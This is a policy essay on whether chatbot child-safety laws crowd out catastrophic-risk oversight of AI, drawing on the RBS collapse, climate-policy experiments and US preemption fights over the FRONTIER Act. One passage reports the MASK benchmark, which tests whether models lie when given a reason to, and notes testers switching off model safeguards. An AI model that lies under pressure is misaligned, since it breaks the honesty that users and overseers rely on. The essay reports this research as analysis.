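Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks in two main ways. *Conduct* regulation dealt with how banks treated customers, such as whether they sold people suitable pensions. *Prudential* regulation dealt with whether banks had enough capital and ready cash to survive losses. At each large bank, the same team, and sometimes the same person, supervised both.

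Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to rescue it. Three years later the FSA published a long account of its own part in the failure. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) includes a count of what the regulator's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007, just before the financial crisis began:

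| Source | Items | Items on prudential risks at banks |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics at board meetings | 61 | 1 |
| Chief executive's reports to the board | 110 | 1 |
| Reports from the director responsible for large banks | 229 | 5 |

That makes seven items out of 400. Even the last five hardly touched on whether any bank was in danger. Three were about European regulation, and the other two were about rival bids by RBS and Barclays for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The discussion of the bids was about how British and Dutch regulators would share responsibility, not whether the purchase was too risky. RBS later led the group that bought ABN AMRO, and the purchase played a significant part in RBS's failure.

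Meanwhile supervisors spent much of their time on a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. Banks had to show, through extensive paperwork and real examples, that they considered customers' interests at every stage from product design to complaints. Supervisors had to review this material and visit the banks. The FSA admits that the programme absorbed a lot of staff and management attention while the risks to banks' solvency were growing rapidly.

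The board probably gave more thought to solvency than its minutes show. The minutes recorded conclusions, not everything members said, and some members recalled informal discussions of risks to the banking system. But those members also said they had thought the risks were manageable.

This is good evidence that work on common harms can crowd out work on disasters, but it doesn't fit the second premise very well, because the FSA did not treat good conduct as proof that banks were solvent. It paid so much attention to conduct because banks and other firms had a poor record, with scandals over pensions, mortgages and investments. It neglected solvency because its leaders, like most bankers and regulators at the time, believed that financial markets were stable and that new international capital rules would keep banks sound.

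A closer match is the *regulatory dividend*, a lighter regime that the FSA offered to firms that were well managed, had good controls and were open with the regulator. RBS received one in 2006 and another in 2007. The number of problems that supervisors told the bank to fix fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in October 2007, a year before it collapsed. Supervisors took cooperation and orderly procedures as signs that they could leave more to the bank, much as American judges gave employers credit for having personnel offices.

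It is unclear how much difference more attention to solvency would have made. The FSA later estimated that RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets, under the stricter definition that regulators adopted after the crisis. The new standard required at least 9.5% in normal times, but the international rules in force before the crisis allowed banks like RBS to operate with very little capital. The FSA's prudential specialists also spent much of 2006 and 2007 checking banks' models for a new version of those rules, which did nothing significant to make RBS safer.

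Politicians were also pressing the FSA to regulate lightly. In 2005 its chairman wrote to the prime minister to reassure him that the agency used far fewer staff to supervise its largest banks than American regulators did. The FSA later judged that its leaders would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were damaging London's competitiveness if they had proposed much tougher supervision before the crisis. Dropping the Treating Customers Fairly initiative would have freed up some staff but not removed this pressure.

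The FSA had some interest in blaming its wide responsibilities, since Parliament had assigned them. But it also said that its own senior managers had designed a deficient approach to supervision.

### The case for two regulators

Michael Taylor, a specialist in financial regulation, had argued for separating these jobs long before RBS failed, in a 1995 paper that called his proposal "twin peaks". *Redrawing the regulatory map* (Taylor, 1997) proposed replacing Britain's patchwork of regulators for banking, securities and insurance with one commission for financial stability and another for consumer protection. Taylor recalls that until the 1995 paper, most people who noticed the structure of regulation at all thought it made little practical difference.

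Britain chose a single regulator instead, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), but reversed the decision after the crisis. In 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority took over supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treat customers. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, argued that a body concerned only with prudential risk would keep paying attention to it even when most people thought the risk was low.

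One drawback of splitting a regulator is that banks have to deal with two sets of supervisors, who may ask for the same information or make conflicting demands. Another is that the two jobs overlap, because a bank that cheats its customers may later have to compensate them. British firms paid out about £38 billion over mis-sold payment protection insurance, enough to matter to a prudential regulator as well as a conduct regulator.

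Agencies can also neglect a danger when they share responsibility for it. Before the crisis, the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP*, Hoban said that in practice nobody took responsibility. He was criticising a system set up by his political opponents, but the risk he described is real. Twin peaks partly avoids it by giving each regulator full responsibility for a separate job.

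American financial regulation was already fragmented, and *The Road From "Twin Peaks"* (Taylor, 2009) described both the single regulator and the twin peaks model as possible reforms. It is still hard to tell whether the British split has made banks safer, because capital rules became much stricter at about the same time.

### Does anyone reason this way about AI?

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues described a related problem in a paper called *Safetywashing*. They gave dozens of models a capability score each, based on tests of general ability such as mathematics and factual knowledge. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each popular safety test correlated with their capability scores.

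Scores on many of the safety tests rose closely with models' general capability. More capable models tended to do better on tests of ethical knowledge, for example, because they knew more about most subjects, including ethics. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in the ordinary way and present the higher score as progress on safety. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to be more dangerous.

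Some of the same researchers later tried to build a test without this flaw. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked each model a question in a neutral setting, asked it again in a situation that gave it a reason to lie, and compared the answers. Larger models gave more correct answers in the neutral setting but were not more honest. Researchers can therefore measure at least one part of safety, honesty, separately from general ability if they design the test to do so.

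Safety scores that rise with capability can mislead people more than injury rates did at BP, where they had little to do with the risk of an explosion. Such a score may be most reassuring when the model is also best at hacking. But this is a flaw in tests that researchers designed to measure safety, not an example of anyone citing a model's good conduct with children as proof that it can't help with a cyberattack.

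A single grade for a whole company can hide poor planning for catastrophic risks. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, graded leading developers on several areas, including current harms and planning for existential safety. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but no company scored above a D on existential safety. Anyone who saw only the overall grade would have missed this, but the institute also published the separate grades and reported the low marks for existential safety as one of its main findings.

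Companies and officials don't always confuse a good record on common harms with safety from disasters. Google's representative told Nebraska legislators about the company's policy of referring users to suicide hotlines because the bill under discussion was about that subject. The safety testers who switched off models' safeguards also distinguished between the two.

The worry about false reassurance can be used to argue against catastrophic-risk oversight as well as for it. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

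None of these examples shows a regulator or legislator relaxing oversight of dangerous capabilities because a company had a good record on child safety. At Texas City, investigators could cite the bonus plan, the vice-president's explanation and how OSHA chose which sites to inspect. Comparable evidence about AI would be an executive's bonus that depended on chatbot complaints but not on the results of hacking tests, or an agency that cut back its testing of a model because the company had a good child-safety record.

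### Where the comparison breaks down

The refinery case applies best to organisations that report safety as a single number. An AI company's leaders, like BP's, rely on summaries. Complaints about chatbots arrive every day, while a catastrophe may never happen, so if one safety team is responsible for handling complaints and preventing catastrophes, its managers will find it easier to show progress on the complaints.

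But engineers already knew how refineries explode. The vent stack at Texas City had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, and BP had a count of leaks that it could have acted on. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes. Moonshot can measure how often its model breaks into software, which is much more relevant than a count of crisis referrals, but no one knows how to turn a score of 81% into a yearly chance of disaster. Without such a figure, people may rely more on what they can count. BP's executives ignored a clear warning, but officials who underestimate the danger from AI may not have had one.

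Both older industries also had legal duties in force before their disasters. In 1990, after the Bhopal leak and a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people in Pasadena, Texas, Congress ordered OSHA to write its process safety rule. British banks had to meet capital requirements, though these were weak. In both cases the rules were poorly enforced or poorly designed. Most American states have no catastrophic-risk law for AI that officials could neglect, so displacement there would have to happen earlier, when legislators decide whether to pass one. Texas City and RBS are much weaker evidence about that decision. If anything, the history of the process safety rule suggests that legislators act on catastrophic risks after a catastrophe, whatever the record on smaller harms.

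Common harms and disasters are also less alike in AI than at a refinery, where a sprained ankle and an explosion are both workplace accidents that the same plant manager is responsible for preventing. But most people know much less about AI models than BP's executives knew about refineries, and companies use the word "safety" for both kinds of harm.

California has split part of this work between two offices. Companies will send their chatbot reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while large frontier developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so neither office has to choose between the two subjects as the FSA's board did. The state attorney general may have to, because that office enforces both the catastrophic-risk law and California's consumer protection laws, and it is likely to receive complaints from families about chatbots far more often than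 evidence that a developer has ignored its own safety framework.

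## Whether a first, smaller measure weakens support for a larger one

Suppose a state has just passed a law on chatbots and children, and a senator then proposes yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Even if nobody trades one bill for the other, the chatbot law could hurt the audit bill's chances in two ways. Voters and legislators may feel that the state has now dealt with AI (*reassurance*), or they may still want the audits but have no time left for them (*limited attention*).

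The two problems need different remedies. Reassurance rests on a mistake, which information can correct. But legislators who already know that a break reminder does nothing about bioweapons can still run out of time in the session to address them, and more information would not solve that.

### Calm voters and crowded calendars

*The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), by the political scientist Murray Edelman (not Lauren Edelman, who studied employers), is the classic account of how laws reassure the public. It argues that regulatory laws often gave an angry public little of what it had demanded, but calmed it anyway because most people saw only that the government had acted. The regulated companies kept paying attention and influenced how officials applied the law. On this account, a chatbot law could reduce public pressure on AI developers whether or not it protected children.

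*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes long quiet periods, when specialists handle a subject among themselves, and short bursts when it reaches the top of the agenda and a lot changes quickly. Committees can work on many subjects at once, but a legislature's leaders can push only a few. A chatbot bill might therefore use up the time that an audit bill needed. It might also help the audit bill, if legislators who are now paying attention to AI decide to pass several laws on it.

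Attention to a risk can fall even when nobody feels reassured about it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, cite a finding by Sisco and colleagues that people and the media gave less attention to climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic, although people stayed as concerned about it as before. Britain's Financial Services Authority may have been both inattentive and reassured before the 2008 crisis, since its board rarely discussed banks' solvency and believed the risks were manageable.

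Comparing states with different legislative calendars offers a rough way to distinguish the effects of limited attention from those of reassurance. The Texas Legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, while California's meets for most of every year. If limited attention is the main problem, narrow laws should hurt broader bills more in Texas, and the effect should fade by the next session. If reassurance is the main problem, the effect should last as long as the narrow law seems to be working.

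### Saving electricity and opposing a carbon tax

Most experiments on this question concern climate policy. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that behavioural scientists, including themselves, were wrong to look for cheap ways to change individuals' behaviour. They think this work diverted attention and support from system-wide policies, such as taxes, and add that corporate opponents of such policies have long encouraged the focus on individuals.

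The political scientist Seth Werfel tested a version of this claim in Japan for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a national campaign had urged people to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed roughly 12,000 people and asked half of them to mark on a checklist the energy-saving steps they had taken. He then asked everyone about a tax increase on carbon emissions. According to Kubota's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017), those who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax. They were also more likely to think that individuals' actions mattered more than the government's, and less likely to call energy and the environment a top national priority.

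Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Support for the tax fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. This fits his explanation that people felt they had done enough, although he could not randomly assign how much electricity anyone had saved. A checklist with a single easy action had no clear effect on support. His test of whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves was inconclusive.

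In Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, the psychologist Susan Clayton suggests another explanation: people want to do their fair share and no more. Her explanation would not apply to AI, because a voter gives up nothing when the legislature regulates chatbots. Werfel's might apply, if voters see the chatbot law as enough progress on AI.

### A cheap policy beside an expensive one

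Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), which Ghasemi and colleagues also review, is closer to the AI case because its smaller measure was a government policy too. That policy was a *nudge*, a measure that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. Electricity companies would put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The larger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

In some of the experiments, one group could choose only between the tax and nothing, while another could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which came first. The table shows the share of people who chose to have the tax.

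| Experiment | Tax alone, or tax first | With the nudge, or nudge first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Repeat | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeat stressing the tax's costs | 46% | 38% | No |
| Larger test stressing the tax's costs | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Same test, with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% | No |
| Order of decisions varied | 61% | 43% | Yes |
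| Order varied, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Order varied again | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tax fell every time the nudge concerned energy, though not always by enough to rule out chance. Over half of the 641 public policy graduates had held jobs that involved public policy, so such experience did not obviously prevent the drop. By contrast, about 86% of people backed the energy nudge whether they considered it before or after the tax.

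A nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan did not change support for the carbon tax. For AI, the effect on support therefore depends largely on whether people see children's chatbots and frontier models as one problem or two. People who see both as "AI safety" may feel that the chatbot law has made a start on the whole subject, while those who see it as child protection, like a rule on car seats, have no reason to change their minds about audits.

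People who dislike a carbon tax may still choose it if the only alternative is to do nothing. Once a nudge is available, they can do something about carbon emissions without paying the tax, so part of the fall in support was not a mistake. A chatbot law might similarly let legislators act on AI without voting for frontier audits, even if it never changed their opinion of those audits.

### What made the effect disappear

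In their last experiment, the researchers tried to restore support for the tax among people who considered the nudge first. When they explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, 72% chose the tax, compared with 60% of those who got no explanation. When they pointed out that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes, 73% chose the tax. Neither message clearly changed support for the nudge.

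This is encouraging, because a legislator could just as easily say that a chatbot law does nothing about cyberattacks. But nobody received these messages while considering the tax first, and the promise of lower taxes would probably have made the carbon tax more popular in either order. The experiment therefore can't show that the messages worked by undoing the nudge's effect. The explanation of how little the nudge would achieve is the better evidence, because it was about the nudge and included no argument for the tax.

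Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting a small action as a step towards a larger goal. For AI, this would mean introducing a chatbot law as the first of several AI laws, though opponents of frontier audits would have good reason to say that no more should follow.

### Studies that disagree

Other researchers have found crowding out too. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment on 1,846 people in New Zealand with small rural properties. Reading about the importance of individual action on energy and waste reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policies, which again suggests that the effect is mostly confined to one subject. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes experiments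 in which material about personal behaviour made people more willing to change how they lived but less willing to vote or demonstrate over the climate.

Ghasemi and colleagues found no such effect for climate policies. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten policies. Some people saw mostly lifestyle changes, some saw mostly government measures and the rest saw an even mix. In a second experiment, 624 Australians saw only one type or took a science quiz instead. People still supported government policies whichever list they had seen, and saw little conflict between the two types.

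A null result is only informative if the experiment was big enough to detect a real effect. Hagmann and colleagues found an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With about 100 people per group, the first experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size in either country. The second had about 200 per group and a more than 80% chance, so its result deserves more weight.

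*Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* surveyed 2,778 Australians in four annual waves from 2021 to 2024. People who did more for the climate at home were also more politically active. But when someone increased their personal efforts, they became neither more nor less politically engaged the following year, according to UNSW's *Recycling isn't a distraction but it won't stop climate change either* (2026). This is evidence against lasting crowding out, and equally against the hope that small steps lead people to larger ones.

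In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. It reduced support only when the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals instead of industry. If that holds for AI, a chatbot law should do little to reduce support for frontier audits, because developers would pay for the audits. Voters might pay slightly more for a chatbot subscription, but that would be a much smaller cost than a tax on heating and petrol. Hagmann and colleagues' results are less reassuring. When they repeated the first test, support for the tax fell by about eight percentage points whether or not they stressed its costs.

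### When companies act first

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments that are closer to the worry about AI companies, because they concern industry's behaviour rather than the respondents' own. Malhotra and colleagues told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined.

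A chatbot law binds every company it covers, so by analogy it might reassure people more than a voluntary pledge from one or two of those companies. The analogy is loose because the voluntary programmes and the stricter regulations concerned the same environmental harms, whereas chatbot laws and catastrophic-risk rules concern different ones. Some experiments suggest that when companies announce changes, public support for legislation can instead rise, possibly because the announcement alerts people to a problem they had ignored, though the effect depends on people's politics.

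### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

The best-known experiments on distraction in AI test the reverse of the displacement argument. Critics often say that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People read five headlines, with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, how serious these would be, or both.

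The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the equivalent ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first study. One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so an occasional stray result is unsurprising.

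This is good evidence that people can worry about two kinds of AI risk at once. It bears on the displacement argument only by analogy, both because the direction is different and because a headline about danger raises alarm, whereas news of a law may lower it. A parent worried about both suicide and cyberattacks could hear about a chatbot law and relax about both.

One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks. The data are public, so researchers can check whether stories about smaller harms reduce concern about larger ones. That check would not test the effect of laws or show how governments spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to treat AI systems as human, says the study leaves the question of governments' time open.

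In all three studies, people were more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue from similar evidence that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, most of the public pressure on AI companies comes from concern about narrow harms. A chatbot law that seemed to solve the mental health problem could therefore reduce the pressure for any AI law, including one on frontier models. But it could also show worried parents that legislators respond to complaints, and encourage them to support the next bill.

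### The experiment still to do

No published experiment appears to test whether a narrow AI law reduces support for catastrophic risk oversight. In a simple version, researchers would tell a random half of respondents that their state had passed a law to protect children from harmful chatbots (as California has), then ask everyone whether they supported yearly independent audits of the most powerful AI models.

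That version has a flaw. To explain the law, the researchers would have to mention chatbots and suicide, which might make people more worried about AI and hide any reassurance. Four groups would deal with this:

- people who read about something unrelated to AI;
- people who read about chatbots harming children, with no mention of a law;
- people who read the same account and learn that the state has passed a law;
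- people who also read that the law does not cover cyberattacks or biological weapons.

If support for audits were lower among people who learned of the law than among those who read only about the harm, that would be evidence that the law had reassured them. If the sentence about cyberattacks and biological weapons raised support again, legislators would have a simple remedy.

The groups would need to be much larger than Hagmann and colleagues' groups of about 200. If 70% of people normally supported audits, each group would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Detecting a fall to 65% would require about 1,400 per group, or 5,600 in all, around half the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

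The survey should also ask people to rank audits against other measures the legislature could take. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) distinguish supporting a climate policy from giving it priority, which matters because governments have limited money and time. Someone might support audits just as strongly after hearing about the chatbot law but move them from third to tenth on their list of priorities. A question about support alone would not detect this change.

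### From survey answers to votes

Even a clear result would be only weak evidence of what legislatures do. Lax and Phillips (2012) compared public opinion with state policy on 39 issues. Policy responded strongly to opinion, but it matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The link between opinion and policy is probably weaker for frontier audits, since few voters choose state legislators based on AI testing.

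Legislators also act on what they believe voters want, and they may be wrong. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement* surveyed 1,500 members of the American public and 500 local policymakers about ways to tackle climate change. Both groups greatly underestimated how many people supported these approaches, especially the ones calling for systemic change. A legislator could likewise assume that a chatbot law had satisfied voters when most of them still wanted audits. An experiment on the public would then find that the law had not reassured voters, even though the mistaken belief that it had was affecting the legislature.

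The results from officials in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments are especially useful because testing officials directly avoids some of these problems. But officials answering a survey don't face the pressure from lobbyists and party leaders that they would face in a real vote. The size of the effect also matters. If support for frontier audits fell from 70% to 60%, a majority would still want them, and a legislature willing to ignore the larger majority could ignore the smaller one.

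## Child-safety and deepfake rules in bargains over AI legislation

Child-safety laws could also displace catastrophic risk oversight through bargaining. In June 2026, the White House was negotiating such a deal with senators. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, the package would have blocked state regulation of AI for three years. In return, Congress would have passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification rule and the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and likenesses.

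These talks fit the third premise of the displacement argument better than anything else in American AI politics so far, but they had not produced a law by the end of November. At that point, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

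### Exemptions and trades

*Preemption* is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, so that states may require more but not less. It can also set a ceiling, which stops states from going further. A *savings clause* lists the state laws that a preempting statute leaves in force, and in AI proposals it usually includes laws that protect children.

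Such an exemption works differently from a trade, so it doesn't always prove that child-safety rules displace broader ones. Suppose 48 of 100 senators want to block all state AI laws, 40 oppose any block, and 12 object only because a block would wipe out child-safety laws. A full block fails 52 to 48. If its sponsors exempt child-safety laws, the 12 change sides and the block passes 60 to 40.

The exemption clearly helped the block to pass. But if no state had ever passed a child-safety law, the 12 would have had nothing to object to, and the block would have passed without an exemption. The child-safety laws therefore protected the frontier laws for a while and didn't leave them worse off than they would have been otherwise.

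In a trade, the 12 senators get something new, a federal child-safety law. Suppose they dislike the block even with the exemption, but want that law enough to vote for a package containing both. The child-safety law is then the only reason the block passes, which makes this a case of displacement.

In the summer of 2025, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated exemptions for child safety and for people's control over their own likenesses in a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were promoting preemption again by November. Blackburn led the drafting in the June 2026 talks, which also offered new federal laws. This suggests that offering new laws can win over people whom exemptions can't,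 although one senator's change of position is thin evidence.

### The order, the framework and Colorado

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed White House advisers to draft a national AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

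The order's child-safety exception applies to that last instruction. The advisers were not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety or a few other subjects, such as a state's own purchases of AI. The exception does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

An executive order also can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy organisation EPIC, pointed out within days of the signing. Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

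The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection" the same day. Congress had not enacted the framework's recommendations by the end of November.

Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by software in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC says the commission has no authority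 to do this.

The lawsuits may not explain the rewrite, since Colorado had already postponed the 2024 act once. But the case is useful because the rewritten law dealt with discrimination, a common harm rather than a catastrophic one. Two weeks later, Polis signed the state's chatbot law. Federal pressure largely left child-safety rules alone but targeted other narrow rules as well as catastrophic-risk rules.

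### Child safety takes the committee's time

Congress continued to advance bills on children's online safety after the June talks. The House had passed a package by the end of the month, but a competing Senate measure made its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills on subjects including addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

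This progress weakened the case for a trade. If children's bills can get through the House and a Senate committee on their own, their supporters have less reason to accept a block on state AI laws in return. They might still accept it if the two chambers can't agree on a text and the White House offers to break the deadlock.

The children's bills also competed with catastrophic-risk legislation for time. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on such legislation with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September he said the committee might hold a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz had called off an earlier markup, due before the Senate's summer break, and had explained that he wanted to concentrate on protecting children.

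The chairman himself gave child safety as the reason for postponing the bill, which is the most direct evidence of limited attention here. He may have had other reasons. An unfinished bill is easy to postpone, and in September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run safety tests.

The delay also did not obviously weaken the bill. The terms Reuters reported in September were strong. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, so the delay kept state frontier laws in force for longer.

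AI bills also stalled in the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. When leaders leave that many AI bills waiting, it is hard to blame child safety for any one bill's delay.

### From a three-year block to the FRONTIER Act

Meanwhile, House members were working on a different bargain, in which states would give up some power over AI in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk. On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state AI laws.

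According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, persuaded her to work with him.

Many of the people the draft was supposed to win over disliked it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the block on state laws, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light rules on transparency and testing.

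The sponsors never introduced the draft in that form. After seven weeks of comments, they turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in July with a much narrower block. Public Knowledge changed sides and praised the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor with an interest in highlighting praise. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was less favorable.

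The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there in September. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats will hold both chambers in that Congress.

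### What section 9 bars and what it saves

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) stops states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. The table lists each area with the federal duties that would replace such state laws. A frontier developer here is one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For very large developers, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

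| What states could no longer require | Federal duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers |
| | Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers |
| Outside audits and verification | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework | Large developers |
| | Assessment, at least every six months, of whether the framework is adequate | Very large developers |
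| Reports of safety incidents | Report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | All frontier developers |

Section 9(c) then saves four kinds of state law:

- laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers;
- rules on how people and companies use or deploy AI, as long as they put no duties on developers about how they build, test or release models;
- laws that protect minors from harm, including rules on sexual content, self-harm, exploitation, age checks and parental controls;
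- rules on a state government's own use and purchase of AI.

A state could therefore require a crisis protocol for teenagers who use chatbots, but not an independent audit of the underlying model. The narrow rule is spared and the broader one blocked, which looks like the pattern in the displacement argument. But the state loses the audit because the federal government would require one, not because anyone accepted the crisis protocol as a substitute.

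Parts of section 9 are unclear, so courts would have to decide whether it preempts existing state frontier laws. "New" obligations might mean only those that states adopt after the federal law passes, in which case existing laws would stay in effect. But the section also forbids states to enforce such obligations, which suggests that laws already in force could be preempted too.

The clause on incident reports is also loosely worded. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and, unlike the other two clauses, is not limited to catastrophic risks. A company that both trains a model and runs a chatbot counts as a developer, so it might argue that the clause stops states from making it report on suicidal users. The savings clause for minors would not cover adult users. The argument would probably fail, because the bill's examples are events such as stolen model weights and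 loss of control, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the section as matching preemption to what the federal law itself governs.

States would keep some power over catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) does not mention whistleblower protections, for example. It stops states from requiring developers to get a licence or other approval before releasing a model, but it does not clearly stop them from forbidding the release of a model that poses an unreasonable danger.

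### Federal audits and emergency powers in place of state rules

No oversight is lost when an equally strong federal law replaces a state law, so the number of state laws that section 9 would remove is a poor measure of displacement.

On paper, the federal duties are stronger than California's in important ways. They include yearly independent audits, which SB 53 lacks. The very largest developers would also need an independent verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks are good enough, which an audit can't do if it checks only whether a company follows its own framework.

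The bill would also give the secretary of commerce emergency powers over a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could suspend or restrict its development, its release or the company's internal use of it. A first, provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and deliberate violators could face ten years in prison.

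All of this depends on federal officials who want to use their powers, and four details of the July text make that dependence risky:

- Section 9 sets no later date for the block on state laws, but developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. One commenter, in a release that Capitol Releases republished, wanted state laws to stand until the federal replacements were ready.
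- Very large developers would have to hire a verifier only from a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for new clients. If it never licensed one, the duty would never begin, and states could not impose their own.
- Officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models more cheaply, some of those models could escape the law.
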